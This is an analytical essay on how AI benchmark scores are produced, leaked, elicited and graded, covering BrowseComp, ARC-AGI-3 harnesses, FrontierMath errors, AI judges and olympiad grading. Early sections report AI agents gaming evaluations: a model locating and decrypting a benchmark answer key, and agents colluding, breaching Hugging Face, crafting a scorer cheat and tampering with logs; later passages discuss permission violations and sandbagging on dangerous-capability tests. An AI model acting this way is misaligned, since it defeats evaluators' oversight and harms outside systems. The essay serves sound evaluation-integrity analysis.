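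BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic gave the benchmark's 1,266 problems to several Claude Opus 4.6 agents (models that use tools to pursue a task), which worked together and could search the web. According to a summary of Anthropic's account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, the answers to 11 problems came from the benchmark's own materials. Most of these were ordinary leaks. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that answers spread through academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model can come across them while searching.

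In two cases, though, the model guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was taking, and found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic knew of no earlier documented case like this. The Decoder reported that the encrypted answers and the information needed to decrypt them were both public.

The effect on the score was small, since 11 problems are less than 1% of the test. We know about the case only because Anthropic examined its own model's records and published what it found. A developer that looked only at the final score would have missed it. The encryption kept readable answers out of data that automated programs collect from the web. That was a sensible precaution when models couldn't do much with an encrypted file, but it offers little protection against a model that can search, write programs and run them.

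Web search can also expose the test questions. A model looking for an answer often puts much of the question into its search query. Anthropic, quoted in a discussion of its account, found that some shopping sites automatically turn such queries into permanent web pages. A later model could find those pages, or a developer could collect them for training without knowing they contained test questions. This is a reason for ARC Prize's ban on web search.

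The second case was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 had taken part in the attack.

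The agents apparently wanted to learn how the test scored them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs. The investigators had to infer the motive from the agents' own records, which calls for some caution because 7% of the transcripts they examined had been faked.

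The two cases suggest several rules for custody. Answers shouldn't be on any machine the model can reach, which for a model with internet access rules out public websites, even if the files are encrypted. The scorer should run on a separate system that receives the model's finished work and sends nothing back during the test. Logs should be recorded from outside the model's environment so that the model can't edit them. If another company stores any of the material, the test's security also depends on that company's security.

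Hiding the scoring code makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the grading is fair. Some tests can be scored with public code safely. On ARC-AGI, for example, a model's grid must match the correct one exactly, and knowing that rule doesn't help the model find the answer. Publishing the code is riskier when the scorer checks for signs that a complicated task has succeeded, because a model with access to the code can try to produce those signs without doing the task. In those cases, an evaluator could show the code to independent reviewers while keeping it from the tested model, or publish it after the test has been retired.

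### Do private tests last longer?

Even a test that stays secret can stop being useful. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that their scores no longer show which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public ones. They concluded that creators shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

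Their measure compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅. They divide the difference by its standard error to get R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. They class an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to have a higher index.

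The comparison between private and public tests is weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been highly saturated, against 29 of the 56 public ones, the difference would not have been statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.11). Akhtar and colleagues compared the index itself, which carries more information than a yes or no, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. The study also used scores from a single point in time, so it can't directly show how quickly each benchmark became saturated.

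The index is also sensitive to how the number of questions enters the standard error. The usual formula uses the number itself, but Akhtar and colleagues used its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. On a 100-question test where the best model scores 55% and the fifth-best 45%, their method gives an index of about 0.82, which counts as high saturation, while the usual formula gives about 0.13, which counts as low. When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice.

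More importantly, saturation doesn't measure contamination. If five developers all build models that can solve 98% of a secret test without training on leaked answers, the test is saturated even though every score is accurate. If only one developer trains on leaked answers, its score may rise well above the rest, which would make the test look less saturated. The study is evidence about how long a test can separate the best models, but it provides very little evidence about whether hiding the questions makes the scores more accurate.

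Using data mostly from before 2026, Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation. Since then, ten entries have tied at 98.5% on the semi-private tasks of version 1. Nobody has shown that those tasks leaked, and much of the rise surely reflects better models. On version 3, the top score rose from 30.2% in late July to 99.95% in early September, although part of that jump may come from a harness that gives models more help with memory. A new version every year may be enough to limit leaks, but it's too slow to distinguish the leading models when scores rise this fast.

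## How much does a score depend on who runs the model?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the hidden games of ARC-AGI version 3. The games and the scoring rule were the same both times. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the main difference was the harness, in particular how much of its own earlier thinking the model could keep. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score near the top.

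Rival models' scores often differ by much less than 37 points, so a reader comparing them needs to know how each tester got the score.

### The parts of elicitation

Whoever runs a model chooses the prompt, the tools, what the model can remember, how long it reasons, how many attempts it gets and how much money to spend.

Small changes to a prompt can affect a score. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record score of 1.5% and a rewording of the standard prompt. The new wording explicitly invites the model to write down anything it might need later when it chooses an action. Under the old wording, a model could reply with only its next action, leaving itself no notes.

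Tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize gives models no tools by default, but it also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

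The cost of a run is an unreliable measure of reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra's run with the most reasoning cost $26,098, while its run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and scored much lower. The run with the most reasoning probably cost less because a model that plans well needs fewer moves. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every published Astra run exceeded that. A strictly enforced cap would probably hurt struggling models most, because they spend their budget on wasted moves.

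The number of attempts can change a result more than any of these. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the model has about an 83% chance of solving the task at least once. One tester could correctly report 20% for a single attempt and another 83% for eight.

The figure for several tries is more useful when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good automatic tests can throw away seven failures and keep the one success, and an attacker needs only one attempt to work. A patient asking about a drug dose can't check the answer that way, so the figure for one try is the relevant one.

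Readers also can't convert one figure into the other using only a benchmark's overall score. A model might score 20% because it has a one-in-five chance on every task, or because it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, its score after eight tries is still 20%. Readers can tell which it is only if the tester publishes results for each task over several runs.

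### Two harnesses for the same games

An ARC-AGI-3 game gives the model a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions the model takes to finish each level, compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline. This is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

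An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of actions, so a model that doesn't retain what it has learned has to keep working it out again. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to select which notes to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning (the text it produces for itself before replying) after each action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

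ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the developer's compaction feature summarises it instead of cutting off the beginning.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and costs on the hidden games:

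| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different rows, though this barely affects the comparison, since the gap is 36 points at maximum effort in both harnesses. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the standard harness and hardly affects them in the adapter, partly because no score can rise above 100%. But Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort, so extra reasoning didn't make up for poor memory.

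The score of 35.2% with no reasoning is twice the score at low effort, which is hard to explain. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so some of the difference may be luck.

The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster across the public and hidden games and all effort levels. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

A large gap remained in November with a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. The 100% score shows customers how well the model can play with the memory features its developer provides. The 70.3% is a narrower measure of how well it copes when it gets the same plain interface as every other model and has to decide for itself what to write down.

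### Is a standard harness fairer?

The main argument for a standard harness is that it keeps the developers' engineering out of the comparison. If every company used its own software, a company with more engineers could win with a worse model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions, regardless of how today's products work.

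OpenAI objected in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games. The company looked through some of the model's attempts and saw it struggling to work out the game afresh on every move. It then ran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with past reasoning left in the conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex keep it too. The standard harness therefore tested the model in conditions that it hadn't been trained for and that most customers would never meet.

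However, OpenAI's post advises outside programmers to switch from an older interface to the one that retains reasoning, so some customers were presumably still getting the weaker performance.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted much of the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that any customer can use, provided they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

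The standard harness also treats models unequally, because someone has to decide which features it includes, and that choice favours the models it suits. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% with its adapter to 49.8% without, a loss of 48 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking at 81.2%, according to Faisal, and ARC Prize's list of results gives it 97.72%. If the higher figure comes from an adapter run, as the similar figures for the other two do, Fable 5.2 lost only about 17 points. It would then be about 2 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with adapters, although it is 11 points ahead in the standard harness.

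Fable 5.2 may be better at keeping its own notes, which is a useful skill, or the standard harness may resemble the conditions Anthropic trains for. Both explanations fit the scores, which weakens the claim that running models on identical software treats them equally.

The adapter makes Astra's moves harder for outside critics to examine, because even ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. In the standard harness, anyone can see the notes Astra relied on by looking at a replay, but with the adapter, much of the reasoning behind a move stays with OpenAI.

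On balance, the standard harness is a reasonable way to study models but a poor guide to what a customer will get. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, clearly labelled, which is the right policy if readers keep them apart. But its results list has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which places GPT-5.6's standard score of 7.78% below GPT-6's adapter score of 99.95%. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize itself published the 62.7% on launch day, so the figure did not come from a rival.

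Comparisons can also mislead when the task sets differ. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5, but Sol played the public games and Opus 5 played the hidden ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, which would favour OpenAI's claim, yet Sol scored higher on them than on the hidden games in the standard harness. If the two settings had multiplied Sol's score on the hidden games by the same factor of 2.9, it would have reached about 22%, well short of Opus 5. This estimate is crude, but it leaves OpenAI's claim unproven.

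### How far a custom harness can go

A model can score much higher when the harness, the software around it, is built for the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such harness, called Schema. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and revise the program when they are wrong. The model then uses the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% on the same games in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

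Some of that last jump comes from extra attempts. If a game scored below 80 on the first run, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Under a rule like this, a game that the model wins half the time counts as a win three-quarters of the time. But two tries would produce a 95% success rate only if each try succeeded about 78% of the time, so the retries can't explain most of the improvement. A bigger doubt is that the harness may not do as well on hidden games, since anyone can study the 25 public ones while building a harness.

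The Kaggle contest gives some evidence on this, because entrants' programs have to play games they haven't seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model that Frieder compressed to run on one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests its guesses about the rules with short batches of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files so they aren't lost when the conversation gets too long. Its best submission scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

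That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, though the two played different games and the Qwen model is clearly the weaker one. Frieder also reports the best of several submissions, and the entry used some extra training as well as better software. He attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case. The model has to learn the rules over a long series of moves, so a harness that loses information lowers the score a lot. In the cybersecurity half of the national institutes' third joint exercise, by contrast, changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. A good harness would help less on a test of short questions, although the choice of prompt could still matter.

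### Two earlier disputes about o3

OpenAI's o3 had already shown that many things can change between an announcement and a later test. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of the model on 100 semi-private puzzles from version 1 of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize tested two levels of computing power at OpenAI's direction. At the lower level, the model generated 6 samples per puzzle and scored 76%. At the higher level, it generated 1,024 samples per puzzle, used 172 times as much computing power, and scored 88%. The score rose by an average of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computing power.

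OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize measured its score as 53% at medium reasoning effort, down from 76% for the preview. Both tests used puzzles from the same semi-private set, so a change of test can't explain the drop. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview and that all its settings used less computing power. The preview had also trained on most of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which the rules allow because the puzzles are meant for training, and the released model hadn't. The two scores are therefore for different systems. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each change contributed to the drop, because the company never released the preview.

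OpenAI, which had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, reported a score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch later measured about 10% for the released version of o3. Epoch suggested that the gap might come from a stronger harness, more computing power or different problems in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had used the 180-problem version of the benchmark, and Epoch used the later 290-problem version.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If Epoch kept those 180 problems and o3 failed all of the roughly 110 new ones, it would still have scored about 15% on the larger set. The remaining difference must come from the model version, the computing power, the harness or luck.

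This table shows what changed in each comparison:

| Comparison | Scores | Model version | Computing power | Problems | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, cheap and expensive settings, ARC-AGI-1 | 76% and 88% | Same | Different | Same | Probably the same |
| o3 preview and released o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 76% and 53% | Different | Different | Same | Unclear |
| OpenAI's and Epoch's tests of o3, FrontierMath | 25% and 10% | Different | Probably different | Different | Probably different |
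| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% and 98.6% | Same | Same setting, different cost | Same | Different |

Only the first and last rows come close to isolating a single cause, because in each one organisation ran the model both ways and published the two results together.

### What makes two scores comparable

For a fair comparison, a report has to give the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the test version, and whether the tasks were public or hidden. Without these details, nobody could have noticed that the two FrontierMath scores came from different problem sets.

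An evaluation report should include the harness's code and prompts, or describe them closely enough for someone else to rebuild them. The description has to cover the tools, the limit on the model's memory, and what happens when the model reaches that limit. If the testers tuned the harness, readers need to know how long the testers spent on it and whether they used the scored tasks.

The report has to state the number of attempts and whether the final answer was chosen by the model itself, by a vote among samples, or by a tester who knew the solution. Only the last method corresponds to the 83% in the earlier example. Repeated runs and the spread of their scores would show how much of a gap between scores is luck.

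A report also needs to state which prices its costs are based on and disclose any spending caps and failed runs. ARC Prize uses retail prices, so outsiders can estimate what a repeat would cost them, though a developer pays much less to run its own model. ARC Prize promises to say when it leaves out a reasoning level and why, and it publishes its testing code and replays of the games. Its biggest omission is repeated runs, which is understandable at these prices.

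### Opposite incentives

A developer gains customers from a high score on a test of useful abilities. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score may spare it expensive safeguards, a delayed release or the attention of regulators. Choices about how to run the model affect both kinds of test, so a developer could put great effort into the first and very little into the second without falsifying anything.

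The GPT-6 Astra announcement contains results of both kinds. Besides the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. This test measures behaviour more than ability, but the tester's effort still affects the result. If a tester sees no violations in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). More runs, or scenarios that tempt the model more strongly, might reveal some violations.

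Developers can benefit from high scores even on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI advertised Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, because many customers want a model that is good at security work, even though the same skills can help an attacker. Developers are probably more tempted to have their models underperform on tests of abilities that few customers would pay for, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

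Outside testers are more likely to get scores that are too low in both cases, because they have less time, money or access. Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 is an example. ARC Prize specialises in this benchmark and, according to Chollet, had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length, but it still used settings that gave the model about a third of the score it could get on the public games.

OpenAI had good reason to track down that problem because the low score made its model look bad. If the games had measured a dangerous ability, the same low score would have suited the company, which would have had no commercial reason to investigate. Underestimates of dangerous abilities are therefore less likely to be noticed and corrected than underestimates of useful ones. Most outside safety evaluators also have more limited access than ARC Prize had.

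A tester can check whether a score is too low by increasing the effort until the score stops rising, but the Astra results show how this can fail. As reasoning effort increased from low to maximum in the standard harness, the model scored 17.5%, 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. The last two increases were less than five points each, so someone who varied only the reasoning effort might have concluded that the model would level off below 70%. With the adapter, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort.

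Anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to vary the memory, tools and number of attempts as well, and each combination needs its own run. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's Astra table, which cover two harnesses and six effort levels with one attempt each, cost about $359,000 at retail prices.

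## Who grades the answers, and who checks the grading?

Nobody challenged the grading in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harnesses, because anyone can check the count of a model's moves against a replay. Grading is harder when the answer is a proof or a long conversation, and a lenient grader can raise a score as much as a better harness can.

Except on leaderboards where the public votes, almost all published scores come from four kinds of grader. An answer key or test program compares the model's answer with something the test's author prepared. An AI judge is another model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. Human experts also read and judge answers, but more slowly. A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

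| Grader | Who controls it | How it tends to err | Can an outsider repeat the grading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or test program | The test's author | The key is wrong, or the program misreads a correct answer | Yes, if the key and the model's answers are public |
| AI judge | Whoever picks the judge and writes its instructions | Leniency, and sometimes a preference for its own family of models | Roughly, for as long as the same judge is available |
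| Human experts | Whoever recruits them | Disagreement about gaps and partial credit | Only by finding other experts |
| Proof checker | Whoever writes the formal statement, since the software is public | It accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | Yes, on their own computer |

### A hidden answer key with errors in it

FrontierMath's answer key was wrong for a long time, even though an answer key looks like the most objective way to grade. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. When the corrected version came out a month later, the figure was 42%, so the later work either found errors the first pass had missed or counted less serious ones.

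Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Errors affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4.

Earlier checks had found far fewer errors. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. If 42% of all problems had errors, a random sample of 35 would have less than a 2% chance of containing eight or fewer flawed ones. The sample may have been unusual, but more likely the reviewers missed some errors, which is easy to do when checking one problem properly can take an expert a day.

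A wrong answer key mostly lowers scores, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore badly misled people who used FrontierMath to judge how close AI was to expert mathematicians, but not people who used it to compare models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the corrected Tier 4. If no one could have earned credit on the flawed problems in the old Tier 4, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. The real ceiling was probably higher, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask.

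Secrecy made these errors harder to find, because hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could see the test problems. OpenAI's part in the 2026 data audit makes practical sense because the company already had the material, but it also gives the company a role in correcting a test of its own models.

An earlier correction shows why OpenAI's rivals might care. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one was wrong, and when Epoch regraded old answers, all five runs that gained credit were of OpenAI models. The other problem was misstated. Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points. There is no sign of favouritism, and OpenAI had some of the strongest models at the time, but Google or Anthropic couldn't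 have confirmed that the new answers were right.

Using AI to look for errors could also introduce bias. A model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the key, so a review by one company's model might mostly find the errors that lowered that company's scores. Reviewing with models from several companies would reduce this risk. In its May announcement, Epoch didn't name the model or models it used.

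Publishing problems helps catch errors, but some still go unnoticed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the first public example problem made no sense as stated. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed and said it was now fixed, but apparently nobody had reported the error before. Another public problem stayed misstated until January 2026, even though several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. People have to work through a problem to notice an error, and few will spend hours doing that for free.

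The same post suggested publishing problems once all the leading models can solve them, but noted that Epoch's deal with OpenAI presumably rules this out. Contracts for future tests could allow it from the start. By then, keeping the problems secret has little value, and publishing them would let outsiders estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

### Do AI judges favour their relatives?

Answer keys work best for short answers. For longer ones, testers often use AI judges because they are cheap and fast. These judges can be too lenient, as the two judges were in the national institutes' test of fraud and data leakage.

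The company that made the judge model may also have a model being tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, an OpenAI model grades the answers of every company's models, including OpenAI's. Even if nobody intends any bias, a judge might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of three AI judges with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to conclude that the judges were biased towards themselves.

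Bias in AI judges is hard to measure, largely because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert human ratings to separate bias from real differences in quality. Nine AI judges scored a set of more than 5,000 prompts and answers, and the study tested whether each judge rated its own answers higher than their quality justified. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they also overrated other models from their own families. Not all the other judges showed this bias. The results show that family bias can happen, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is in today's models, because the judges tested are several generations old.

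A small bias in the judge could change which of two closely matched models scores higher. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of one model's bad answers and 10% of the other's. Their scores will be 62% and 64%. Many newly announced records beat the previous best by about two points.

An AI judge has less room for favouritism when it only compares a short answer with a reference answer, as on Humanity's Last Exam. It may still have to decide whether two complicated formulas are equivalent, and on hard mathematics the choice of judge can change which model ranks higher. The safest practice is to use judges from different companies and have people grade a sample without seeing the AI verdicts. Publishing the models' answers would also let others regrade them with another judge. The owner of a commercial judge model may withdraw it, and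 then nobody can repeat the original grading exactly.

### The olympiad's graders

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Students write full proofs, so the graders, called coordinators, have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap or an unfinished argument. Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, described helping to prepare the marking scheme for one problem. The coordinators first tried the problem, then discussed the possible solutions, and the first draft of the scheme took most of a day.

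In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The announcement, preserved in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two exam sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists to grade the proofs. They worked independently and reached a "unanimous consensus", according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. The olympiad had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest that didn't use natural language, but OpenAI declined because it was focusing on natural-language models.

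Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its model had solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points out of 42. It said that IMO coordinators had graded and certified the result using the same criteria as for students. OpenAI also claimed 35 points, but its graders didn't have the official marking scheme. The threshold for gold was 35, so losing one point would have meant silver.

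The companies also disagreed about timing. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the IMO board had asked AI companies to wait to announce their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had spoken to a board member before announcing, and had waited until after the award ceremony as asked.

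Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points in the company's announcement. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, he also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". The IMO couldn't tell how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

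Some coordinators were much more critical. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the students' team leaders and consult one another to keep marks consistent. According to the same account, no formal agreement or rules governed the AI entries. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by another of that year's graders, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators is very different from using a channel that all the officials have endorsed.

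Neither critic identified the companies at the party. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence that coordinators accepted DeepMind's proofs, but it doesn't show that those proofs went through every step that a student's would. DeepMind's grading was more independent than OpenAI's, since OpenAI chose its own graders, but it's unclear how much more.

Both companies published their proofs, which probably did more for the credibility of the scores than either set of graders. One person in the discussion of the coordinator's account read both companies' answers to three of the problems and thought all six answers would most likely get full marks. But a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made or whether the prompt contained a hint, and neither company had published its prompts at that point.

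### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu each announced that its AI had scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 students who competed got the same score. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, which gave the fullest account of the grading, reports that the companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

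*Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a short notice on a Chinese news site, reports that Huawei entered by special invitation from the IMO and quotes Dolinar congratulating it on "a perfect score of 42 points". The organisers therefore appear to have graded both entries, though the evidence is the president's quoted statement for Huawei's and the company's own word for Xiaohongshu's. The IMO's news page (2026) covered the closing ceremony and two former contestants' Fields Medals that July, but had no item about AI scores. Readers still depend on the companies to learn what the graders decided. A company that did badly could keep quiet, whereas students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem.

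According to the same news page, OpenAI would give ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to the contest's gold medallists. Nothing suggests that the gifts affected any grading, but an organisation that certifies AI results should be careful about accepting them from AI companies.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also gave the 2026 problems to four AI models and reported a perfect 42 points for each. One of the models came from Anthropic, in which Menlo has invested. His test isn't official grading, but it makes the companies' scores more believable because it suggests several models could get perfect scores.

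The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has written rules for AI entries (IOAI, 2026). Organisations that enter AI models register in advance and pay a fee. Each may nominate one representative to the jury for the AI track, if the existing jury and board approve. Representatives can raise questions and propose decisions about the competition. Written arrangements are an improvement on informal ones, but it would be better if entrants could appeal to the jury without sitting on it.

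### When experts grade research

Olympiad problems come with known solutions. In 2026 a project called First Proof gave AI systems the harder task of proving results from mathematicians' own research. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that about 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four systems, and that proofs for seven of the ten problems passed.

The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some answers were borderline enough to leave the final scores uncertain. The graders also had two days for work that normally takes journals six months or more.

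First Proof handled the disagreement well. Harvard FAS published a chart of each reviewer's grade for each problem and system, with borderline answers marked separately. Some of the borderline answers had mathematical errors, while others cited earlier work inadequately. A reader who thinks citations shouldn't count can recalculate the result, which is impossible when a company reports only that its graders agreed.

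### Letting a computer check the proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A person or model states a theorem formally, then writes a proof in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small core program checks the steps and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote it.

Epoch's benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, uses Lean as its grader. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

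The test has no hidden answer key that could contain errors, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs and the full records of its own successful attempts where these have been published. A rival who suspects that Epoch favours OpenAI can run a proof through Lean and get the same result, which nobody could do with the two corrected Tier 4 problems.

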